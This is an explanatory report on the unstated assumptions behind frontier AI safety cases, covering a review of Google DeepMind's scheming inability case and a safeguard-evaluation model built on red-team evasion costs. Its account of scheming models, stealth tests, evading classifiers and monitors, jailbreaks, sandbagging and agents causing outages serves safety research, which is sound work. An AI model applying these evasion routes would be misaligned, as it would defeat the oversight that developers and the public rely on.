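# What AI safety cases assume about the world around the model

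## Where the outside world enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write them for regulators, who often must approve the argument before granting a licence. Since about 2024, researchers and AI developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that wants to release such a model or use it internally explains why serious harm is unlikely enough and gives the evidence for this.

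A model may be safe behind a monitored chat page and unsafe on a server that nobody watches. The writer of a safety case therefore has to describe the operating context in which the conclusion should hold: the users, tools, permissions, oversight and surroundings. Much of this context lies outside the developer's control. Anything in it that must be true for the argument to work is a background assumption, whether or not anyone has written it down.

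### Where the practice comes from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. Other industries followed after disasters. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the Windscale nuclear accident, the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash among the accidents that forced a rethink. These industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes, but an operator could obey every rule in a code and still miss a hazard that its writers had not foreseen. The safety case required the operator to argue that the risk itself was low enough.

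The record of safety cases in aviation is mixed. By 2014 about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case drawn up in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram for safety arguments. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) reports that aviation regulators still did not widely require safety cases, although some operators used them voluntarily. The RAF's Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls the accident "a pure technical failure". Haddon-Cave had led the official review of the loss, and safety engineers still use a phrase from that period, "paper safety", for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

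### The parts of a case, in a small example

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective fixes what "safe enough" means. Arguments break it down into smaller claims and explain why the evidence, such as test results, supports them. Scope covers the context and the assumptions. Their own sketch of a case for an imaginary chatbot comes down to five lines:

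1. Main claim: the chance that the chatbot causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
2. Argument: the chatbot could cause such an event only if it had certain dangerous abilities, and it has none of them.
3. Evidence: experts named the abilities, evaluators tested for them, and an outside red team (people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) wrote a report.
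4. Context: anyone with a free online account can use the chatbot. A second AI system watches the traffic and flags suspected violations to a member of staff.
5. Assumption: any abilities gained after release will stay within a buffer. The buffer allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. Beyond it, the developer must prepare a new case.

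A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or the ability to work in many steps.

Very little of this concerns the chatbot alone. The experts who named the dangerous abilities in line 3 had to judge what an attacker can already do without help. Line 4 works only if an account roughly corresponds to a person and the staff member has time to read the flags. Line 5 is a forecast of what many strangers will build.

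### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), sorts the possible arguments into four types. In their example, one could argue that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is not a thief (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches that the diamond is secure (deference). They expect developers to move through the types in that order as models become more powerful.

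An inability argument claims that a model cannot cause a given harm. Clymer and colleagues define it as holding in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with ample computing power, but it still depends on the skill of attackers, the pace at which other people's software improves and the developer's security. A red team lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that a model capable of the real thing should manage. If the model still fails them after training on human demonstrations, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. This conclusion also assumes that the model will remain incapable while people modify it, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold, the software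 built around a model, for a given task. A developer can allow a wide margin of safety, or can watch the progress of scaffolds and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal is possible only while nobody else has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A control argument holds only if the restrictions around the model, such as monitoring and isolation, keep working and the people who run them keep doing their jobs.

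In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the model could do serious harm but argues that it will not. Evaluators test its behaviour in many circumstances, and the developer then has to argue that the behaviour will persist throughout the deployment window, the period that the case covers. This requires the tests to resemble real use, and Clymer and colleagues give examples of how the two can differ. A model may withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its refusals) from a few testers but fail once the public puts in far more effort, and a model whose preferences drift slowly may look fine in a short test. Releasing the model in stages lets the developer see isolated failures becoming more common, but it gives much less warning of many copies failing at once. The developer therefore needs to know how hard people will try to jailbreak the model, how long the systems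 will run and what situations they will encounter.

Deference means accepting the word of AI advisers that another AI system is safe. The advisers must be at least as reliable as human decision-makers and must consistently give their best judgment. How reliable humans are is a fact about the world, and someone has to be able to check the advisers against that standard. This is awkward because, as Clymer and colleagues note, developers most want to defer on questions they cannot evaluate themselves, such as what thousands of pages of research imply about a system's safety.

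Developers can combine types of argument in a safety case. In a safeguard argument, they accept that a model could help cause harm and rely on refusals, filters, account bans and similar measures to keep the risk low.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins et al., who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the form of the safety case without the practice around it. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both justify the method by its use in other industries. The York group argues that this justification holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. In those industries, work on the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The group points out that aircraft are safe to fly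 because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded. A frontier AI case usually starts near the end of this process, with tests in which the developer found nothing dangerous enough to prevent release.

Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that outside experts write a "risk case" against each safety case. They say that the UK Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that these were originally meant to replace safety cases. They do credit the AI work with rigorous evaluation methods and a valuable way of thinking about deployment risks.

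The AI researchers have been fairly open about how early their work is. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called its planned cases "sketches" and said that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It started anyway so that researchers could see which evidence and open questions to work on before such models arrive. It wanted the sketches to be detailed, even where it had to guess the details, because holes are easier to find in a detailed sketch than in a high-level argument. Buhl and colleagues warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. They also ask developers to treat a case as a living document and to track indicators after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but find the treatment brief.

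Another reply is that the older practice does not fit AI as it stands. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that build on it.

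These replies answer the charge of immaturity well but are weaker on the charge about upkeep, which matters more for assumptions about the outside world. Maintaining a safety case for as long as the system runs gives engineers regular chances to notice that its surroundings have changed, which a developer who makes the case only once, at release, doesn't get.

### Three states of an assumption

Maintaining a safety case can only cover the assumptions someone has thought to check. Clymer and colleagues make justifying "deployment assumptions" a separate step in writing a case, and their examples show that these assumptions can differ widely in how well supported they are.

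A developer can state an assumption about the outside world in its safety case and have it tested. One example is the assumption that outsiders will not steal the model's weights without meaningful help from AI systems. One proposed test is to have independent auditors attack the developer's security. The result is good evidence, as of the test date, about attackers as skilled as the auditors.

Other assumptions are stated but untested. For example, a developer might write that companies allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) will follow the terms of service, without having measured whether they do. Because the assumption is stated, a reviewer can at least ask for evidence.

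The third state is unstated. In the chatbot example, nobody wrote that the member of staff can keep up with the flags, and a reviewer could approve all five lines without thinking about it. An argument's name can also mislead readers. Google DeepMind presented its case on scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend) as an inability case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that it was really a control case, because it relied on oversight that a customer does not receive with the model.

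Component makers in other industries routinely publish the conditions under which their safety claims hold. These conditions appear in a safety manual under the industrial standard IEC 61508, as assumptions of use under the car industry's ISO 26262, and as application conditions on the railways. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to publish such conditions too. In their worked example, a fictional robot maker uses an AI model to write product code. They list what the company's safety case relies on but does not assure: the base model as supplied, the internet, the company's corporate functions, laws and regulators, and the decision-maker. Such a list makes the assumptions explicit but does not test them.

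### Change that happens anyway and change the deployment causes

An assumption that was true at release can become false for two different reasons, and the difference affects how a developer should count the risk. Uplift is the risk with the AI system deployed minus the risk without it. With the surroundings written in, that is:

uplift = R(system deployed, world with the deployment) − R(no system, world without it)

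Tests before release estimate both terms as if the world would stay as it is on the day of the test. Some change will come regardless, since a rival may publish a stronger model or hobbyists may write better scaffolds. Such changes affect both terms, but not necessarily by the same amount, so their effects cannot be assumed to cancel out.

Deployment also changes the world, and that change enters only the first term. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an earlier review by Barrett and others, describes how an organisation can come to rely too heavily on AI and let its safety practices drift, creating a weakness that a later model exploits. Clymer and colleagues point out that if hospitals, electric grids and food suppliers come to depend on AI systems, shutting those systems down becomes dangerous in itself. The inability argument above relied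 on withdrawal as its fallback, so a commercially successful deployment can weaken a premise of its own safety case.

A developer can watch for changes in the outside world and set a point at which to revise the case. Testing before release is of limited use for changes that the deployment itself causes, because they haven't happened yet. Releasing the model in stages and measuring the effects at each stage is a more natural check.

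### Five changes to hold against a case

"Society reorganised around AI" is too vague to test an argument against, so we replace it with five concrete changes. For each change, a developer has to work out whether the argument's conclusion would still hold if it happened, but doesn't have to predict that it will. The chatbot example illustrates this test.

1. AI agents act for most users. The chatbot case treats an account as a person who types requests and can lose access. If one person directs hundreds of agents through many accounts, a harmful project can be spread so thinly that no single account looks suspicious.
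2. Developers and users add tools and memory after release. The evaluators' results describe the model with the tools it had that day. The buffer allows for expected progress, but one new connection, say to a laboratory's ordering system, might open a route to harm that no forecast of average progress covered.
3. Attackers have AI labour. The experts chose their list of dangerous abilities with some picture of an attacker's skill and patience in mind. With cheap AI labour an attacker can try jailbreaks around the clock, or get from another model the step that the chatbot cannot supply.
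4. Much of the model's input comes from other AI systems. If the evaluators mostly wrote their test prompts as people would, a good record on those prompts says less about a model that spends its day reading messages from other models.
5. Reviewers, regulators and defenders themselves rely on AI. The member of staff may hand the flags to an AI assistant, and then two AI systems, possibly with the same blind spots, do what the case assigned to one system and a person.

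The fifth change also affects the people who judge the case. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that AI tools may now select, summarise or produce the evidence, and that systems may change too fast for people to maintain the argument by hand. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written documents can look coherent with no real human understanding behind them. They also say an AI agent inside an organisation could in principle interfere with the review itself, for instance by making the case too complicated for the decision-maker to understand. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood their system. When AI has written much of the case, a reviewer has to check that understanding separately.

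## Finding the assumptions a safety case does not state

A reader cannot search a document for a sentence that nobody wrote. To find an unstated assumption, a reviewer has to start from the argument and ask what else would have to be true for this evidence to support this claim. Four steps make the job manageable:

1. Write out the top claim in full: which system, who uses it, where, what harm the claim rules out and for how long.
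2. Take the pieces of evidence one at a time and list the facts about the outside world that each one needs.
3. Suppose that each fact in turn is false, leave everything else alone, and check whether the top claim still follows. If it doesn't, the fact is a background assumption. Its negation is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim in the case or the step that leads to it.
4. Sort the assumptions by state (stated and tested, stated but untested, unstated) and mark those that carry the most weight. An assumption carries a lot of weight if much of the argument falls with it and nothing else in the case would make up for the loss.

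Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is a good one to try this on because both the argument and a detailed outside review of it are public. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) argues that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, was published in April 2026.

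The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and challenging safety cases. Its standard is that no credible doubt should remain that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they drew a model of the system, traced routes to harm, weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases. Their pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the objections they later developed in detail, which suggests that reviewers with less time could still find many of them.

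The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. When they call something missing, it is missing from what the company published. Google DeepMind may hold hazard logs or system diagrams that they never saw. They applied the standard for a case that supports a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether this case had done so. The model card (the fact sheet published with the model) cites the case, but the company's safety framework, its policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case before.

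### Who, where and for how long

The top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram of the argument is that even a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could not do severe harm in the deployment concerned. The diagram uses the placeholders X and Y for the model and the deployment. The paper's text narrows the claim to harm through scheming by a model in "internal deployment", but leaves most of the details unspecified.

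The reviewers could not work out which teams would use the model, for what work, or who would oversee it. "Internal deployment" might mean Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A bad change to Android could reach billions of people, so the two readings require very different amounts of evidence. The reviewers also found no description of the system itself, which could be the language model alone or the model together with its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

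The paper covers "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months, but it names no measured value or event that would end the claim sooner. The reviewers see a difficulty in this because, during those months, the developer is trying to improve its models' planning, their grasp of what other people think and their awareness of their own situation. These abilities make the product more useful, but they are also among those that could undermine the safety case.

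Google DeepMind also sets no threshold for "severe" harm in the paper, and in another document it leaves that question to society. The reviewers therefore defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

For comparison, Barrett and colleagues filled in all of these blanks in August 2026 for a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp. The claim is that RobotCorp's coding agent, built on Gemini 2.5, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the life of the products that contain the agent's code. "The agent" means a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but cannot merge it into the product until the company has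 repeated its checks. The paper does not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure and lists this as an open defeater, but the claim is specific enough for a reader to know what would prove it wrong.

### What the evidence needs from outside

With the placeholders and the diagram set aside, Google DeepMind's argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth, the skill of acting against its overseers' wishes without their noticing.
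2. It would also need at least basic situational awareness. This covers knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, using those facts towards a goal, and seeking out new ones.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness.
4. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

Premises 1 and 2 make up one branch of the diagram and premise 3 the other. The logic is valid, and the absence of either ability would be enough to support the conclusion. But this depends on the first branch being right that severe harm requires both abilities. If a stealthy model could do severe harm without situational awareness, perhaps because someone had put the relevant facts in its prompt, then failing awareness tests would no longer be evidence that it was safe. The reviewers recommend that the developer show that the model lacks both abilities.

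Google DeepMind supports premise 1 with an analogy to employees. It holds that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, that AI agents will work under comparable oversight, and that AI agents are like humans in the ways that matter. If so, only a model as stealthy as the most skilled humans could get past the controls. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the claim about humans. The reviewers looked for these and found only one short paragraph, with the assertion that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. The premise about how well organisations control their staff, which is entirely about the world outside the model, therefore rests on an intuition.

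For premise 2, Google DeepMind appeals to expert consensus and cites two sources. The reviewers think these sources support a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the sources also describes alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

Premise 3 rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests have few human results to compare with, and those are noisy. The reviewers found only two of the five informative, one on covering tracks and one on evading a classifier. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it must edit a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers conclude that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks the measured behaviours, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would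 matter in deployment.

The second of these claims follows from the first only if the model's surroundings in deployment add nothing important to what it could do in the test. The reviewers' own model of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the memory store, the tool gateway and the incident response. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examine one of the eleven, the language model itself. The other components can make up for what the language model lacks. A prompt or a stored note can supply information it failed to find for itself, and a scaffold can chain together small steps that each look harmless to a monitor.

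### Supposing that oversight fails

The third step is to negate these facts, and the claim about human employees is the natural one to start with. The reviewers could point to actual cases where it was false.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers put the loss at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although they cite an estimate that the outage could cost the UK economy *up to* £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure required any skill at concealment, because in each case a single change went through a channel with far-reaching access and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

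Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers chose for severe harm, so it does not count as severe by their definition. That leaves only CrowdStrike, but one counterexample is enough to refute a premise that something "cannot" happen. Google DeepMind could adopt a narrower premise, that ordinary oversight stops people who *intend* severe harm. Both examples were accidents, so they do not directly refute this premise, but they make it harder to believe. If a company can let through an honest mistake of this size, a saboteur can submit a change that looks like an honest mistake. The saboteur then needs access and knowledge of what will break more than top human-level stealth.

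The other two parts of the analogy are also doubtful, and Google DeepMind raised most of the doubts itself. It lists as defeaters that AI agents act faster than people and have more opportunities to do damage. They may also have superhuman skill in a narrow field such as coding, produce more code than staff can properly review, and work under weaker oversight because oversight costs money. In one of the company's stealth tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The comparison with human employees weakens further if the people checking an agent's work come to rely on AI for the checking, which is one of the five changes listed earlier.

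The reviewers call Google DeepMind's case unusually explicit, compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, about the structure of its argument, its dependence on tests and some of its own defeaters. They also praise the company for releasing the tests for others to use, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field more than a fault of one company. But they criticize Google DeepMind for stating that the case would hold in the near future despite the defeaters without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

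Negation tests only the facts that someone has already listed, so the reviewers also worked backwards from the harm. In one of their scenarios, an engineer uses a coding agent on systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. Later, under a normal variation in load, the settings cause a cascading failure that takes down payment processors, airlines and hospitals that rely on Google's cloud. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness, and the harm would occur even if all of Google DeepMind's test results were correct.

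The reviewers judge the scenario moderately plausible, but they have not measured its likelihood. It also counts only against the broad claim in the diagram, because it involves a blunder and the text of the paper concerns scheming. Even so, working backwards showed that the developer relies on its own staff not to give an agent more access than they can supervise, which studying the premises would not have suggested.

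### Sorting what the search turns up

The table sets out the main outside facts from the search, with the consequence of negating each.

| Outside fact | If it is false | State |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm | Premise 1 loses its support | Stated, untested, with at least one counter-example |
| Staff oversee AI agents at least as well as they oversee people | A model needs less stealth than the tests looked for | Stated, untested; the developer lists doubts |
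| AI agents resemble employees in speed, output and skill | A model needs less stealth than the tests looked for | Stated, untested; the developer lists doubts |
| Prompts, memory and tools add nothing important to the model's abilities | Failed tests say little about deployment | Partly stated: the developer mentions better scaffolds |
| Staff give agents only the access that they can supervise | Severe harm needs no scheming | Unstated |
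| A fault inside the deployment cannot spread to Google's products or the wider world | The scale of possible harm grows enormously | Unstated |

No assumption in the table is both stated and tested. Google DeepMind's argument depends most on the one in the first row. Without it, a model might do severe harm with quite ordinary stealth, so its failure to reach the top human level would not be reassuring. The top claim would then depend on situational awareness alone, which was measured with eleven tests, nine of them nearly identical.

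Statements that everyone knows to be inaccurate can be sorted further. Barrett and colleagues borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough to help people understand the system. Engineers rely on these all the time, and a safety case without any would be unmanageable. A reviewer has to judge whether a given simplification is true enough for the decision at hand. If it isn't, it may still serve as an assumption for the sake of argument, or it may have to be recorded as a defeater.

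Barrett and colleagues applied this sort to four simplifications from Google DeepMind's case: that human stealth can stand in for AI stealth, that human oversight works equally well on AI, that situational awareness has exactly three components, and that a model without stealth and situational awareness cannot do unacceptable harm. None of the four passed. Three became defeaters because there was too little evidence for them, and the fourth, on oversight, was no longer in the case by then.

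### What replaced the oversight premise

RobotCorp had hoped to use Google DeepMind's argument as one component of its own safety case, the way a car maker uses a supplier's safety documents. Its first draft therefore inherited the premise that a company's existing oversight would work as well against an AI agent as against human employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the premise because it contained no quantity and no measurement could test it. Nobody could show it to be wrong, and a premise like that gives a safety case no protection. They left it in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what happened.

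They replace it with a claim that someone could test. RobotCorp's code checks must prevent or detect at least a proportion E of harmful changes before they enter the product, with a false alarm rate that the developers can tolerate. Testers would measure E by planting harmful changes and counting how many the checks catch. The claim also specifies an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, can read the whole codebase and the rules of the review process, and can spread an attack over any number of separate changes. The opponent cannot write to the systems that do the checking or to the record that links each change to an approved request.

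The new checks do not depend on a human outwitting the agent. They cover every change, not just a sample. The checking tools run where the agent cannot reach them, and the company picks tools that should not all miss the same problems. Another check examines the agent's whole history of changes, in case individually harmless changes are harmful in combination.

The replacement had a large effect on the list of defeaters, ten of which concerned oversight. Four no longer applied, because they were objections to the idea that a human reviewer can beat the agent, and the case no longer relied on that idea. Three concerned timing, such as harmful code that has already shipped when the company discovers the problem, and needed separate answers. One was only partly answered, because a check can confirm that a change matches an approved requirement but not that the requirement was right. Another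 was left to the physical limits built into the robots. The authors left alone the last defeater, that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, on the grounds that the checks read the code itself and do not depend on earlier test results.

This improves the argument but does not yet make anyone safer. E has no value yet, and the evidence for every new check is marked "to be gathered". The check on the agent's whole history has no standard precedent, so nobody knows what performance to expect. RobotCorp's decision therefore changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. The draft also keeps the inherited inability argument as one of its three supporting arguments, although the authors call it flawed and expect to remove it. The lead author and one other team member had worked on the April review, so the withdrawal applies that review's criticism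 rather than independently confirming it.

The new version also makes background assumptions, including that the checking tools fail in different ways and that the agent did not help build them. One open defeater in the RobotCorp case is that people who work with the agent for long enough may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The authors rate this as severe and say that neither more evidence nor a better argument can remove it.

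They found other gaps by comparing the case with the UK National Protective Security Authority's guidance on employees who turn against their organisation, since a scheming AI agent is somewhat like such an employee. The RobotCorp case omitted agents that manipulate staff or make a malicious employee more skilled. It also excluded agents that help an outsider access the company's systems, on the grounds that misuse belonged in another safety case. A reviewer who only negated the stated premises could have missed all three gaps, because each involves a person who does not appear in the argument.

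### How often developers state their assumptions

Google DeepMind's case might have been unusually incomplete. The closest thing to a survey is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their group, SaferAI, also contributed to the review of Google DeepMind's case, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

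One criterion is whether a company clearly outlines the assumptions its safety measures depend on. For full marks, a framework must name the key technical assumptions and justify them with stress tests and confidence levels. Such assumptions might be, for example, that no model is hiding its abilities undetected or that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A second criterion, closer to the operating context, is whether the company watches for changes in risk outside the model, such as more successful cyberattacks that use AI, a different population of users or better scaffolds.

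Each score takes one of seven values: 0% if the framework never mentions the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for thorough treatment, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher first scored these two criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies.

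| Company | States essential assumptions | Monitors outside risk |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

The median score is 10% in the first column and 5% in the second. Even the highest scores took rather little to earn. Google DeepMind got 50% for assumptions because it acknowledged that its measures against loss of control depend on assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, though it didn't set out which ones each measure needs. Meta got 25% for recognising that deception by a model could make test results unreliable. On outside risk, Google DeepMind refers in its framework to information that does not come from testing the model,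 including the company's own progress in speeding up AI research. Meta notes in its framework that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these scores. They scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company could score well with a badly designed process. They took each framework at face value, so scores may be too high for a company that breaks its promises and too low for one that does more than it publishes. Distinguishing "partially" from "moderately" addressed requires judgement, although they publish their reasoning for every score. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

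The study has two further limits. It scored safety frameworks, which are general policies, rather than safety cases for particular systems. It also excluded documents such as Anthropic's risk reports, along with model cards and research papers, so Google DeepMind got no credit for the defeaters listed in its scheming case. A low score therefore does not prove that a company's safety cases omit their assumptions, but it does mean that a reviewer will seldom find those assumptions in the framework and will have to look for them in each safety case.

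The other limit is that the first criterion applies only to measures against loss of control, and all its examples are about the model. A company could score 100% on it without mentioning its users, its attackers or its reviewers' workload. The second criterion does cover the world outside the model, but the two together account for only about 1.2% of the overall score. Anthropic ranked first overall with 34%, though it scored 10% for stating its assumptions and 0% for monitoring the outside world.

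## Users and attackers: testing a safeguard argument with numbers

When a developer puts its assumptions into numbers, a reviewer can change them one at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds. A reviewer can test the safeguard argument in AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* this way. The paper is an example safety case that AISI wrote in 2025 with the AI safety group Redwood Research, the research training programme MATS and MIT. An imaginary developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer argues that refusals, monitoring, account bans and quick repairs keep the added risk below a set limit. These safeguards work by slowing down people who try to misuse the assistant, so the argument depends on who those people are, how many of them there are and how much time they have.

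### Measuring safeguards in time

Experts first assemble a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of such a project. The team that builds the safeguards does not see the requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them. Red team members then try to get the assistant to answer each request. They may reword it, split it up and piece the answer together from several conversations. They can submit their answer so far at most once every five minutes, and each time they learn how close it comes to the answer the assistant gives with its safeguards off.

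The developer records how much time the red team needs. Plotting total time against the number of requests fulfilled gives the evasion-cost curve. If the curve keeps climbing steeply, each new answer takes a lot of work. If it climbs and then goes flat, the red team has probably found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request.

The curve is only useful if the red team is at least as good as the real attackers, so the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate. The contractors hold no shares in the developer, which drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public can join through a bounty programme that pays only for success. All participants can use the resources a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They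 can also attempt the requests in any order, whereas a real novice would need the answers in a particular sequence. Testing continues after release because new jailbreaks will appear and AISI expects more people to look for them.

### From delay to risk

A calculation then turns the curve into an estimate of yearly harm. It has these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
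| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| T | Time a person puts into an attempt; it varies, with probability density f(t) | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t if no assistant is deployed | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the assistant, safeguards off | Threat experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
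| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time, safeguards off | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | The red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the assistant, safeguards on | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E |

R(none) is the yearly risk with no assistant, R(post) is the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant, and the uplift U is the difference:

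R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R(post) − R(none)

Both integrals run from t = 0 upwards. Each averages the chance of success over the amounts of time people spend. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying by D gives the expected damage.

The published version of the formula for R(none) contains what must be a misprint. It has p_pre, the chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant, where it should have p_none, the chance without an assistant. The paper defines p_none but never uses it, so the intended formula is clear enough. Safeguards can only lower the chance of success compared with the same assistant without them, so the printed formula would never give an uplift above zero, and every safeguarded assistant would pass.

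The red team's result enters through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice who makes requests at a rate Q needs time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a novice makes two requests a day and needs 40 answers, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice needs 50 days, and somebody who gives up after six weeks will not finish. In the calculation, safeguards reduce risk only by delaying people past the point at which they give up.

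### What the calculation assumes about people

The attackers in the example are all rather alike. Each is a novice with less than $30,000 to spend. The authors list six further assumptions:

1. A novice can succeed only by spending at least two weeks, the minimum that counts as an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they fall evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
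4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Safeguards slow novices down but do not change what they ask or in what order.
6. A novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from making more.

The paper says that some of these assumptions are false, without marking which. According to the paper, a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. It also describes the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and predicts that threats, AI abilities and the other steps on the route to harm will change over time. This is much more candid than most of the documents Stelling and colleagues scored. But the six assumptions, though stated, are still untested, because the evidence for them is expert assessment.

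Whether attempts are independent matters less than one might expect, because the average number of successes per year is the same whether they come separately or in clusters. It does matter if people learn from each other, which raises the chance of success during the year, or if several successes at once overwhelm the emergency services, so that each does more damage.

The sixth assumption matters more than its position in the list suggests. In deployment, the developer repairs known holes in the safeguards every 24 hours. In the test, it does so every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first, because experts judge that a novice cannot use more than three answers a day. If the novice had AI agents that could work through 300 answers a day, a real attacker with a universal jailbreak would get 300 useful answers before the next repair, but a tester would get three.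 Even with a better red team, the test would understate the number of useful answers an attacker could get by a factor of 100.

The fourth assumption excludes a whole type of change. Since a, D and f(t) are the same in both risks, the formula reduces to

U = a × D × (P_post − P_none)

where P_post and P_none are the average chances of success with and without the assistant. The assistant can therefore make an attempt more likely to succeed, but it cannot cause anyone to make an attempt, to persist for longer or to aim at something worse. A developer that suspects any of these effects has to give the two risks separate values for a, f(t) or D.

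### A worked example

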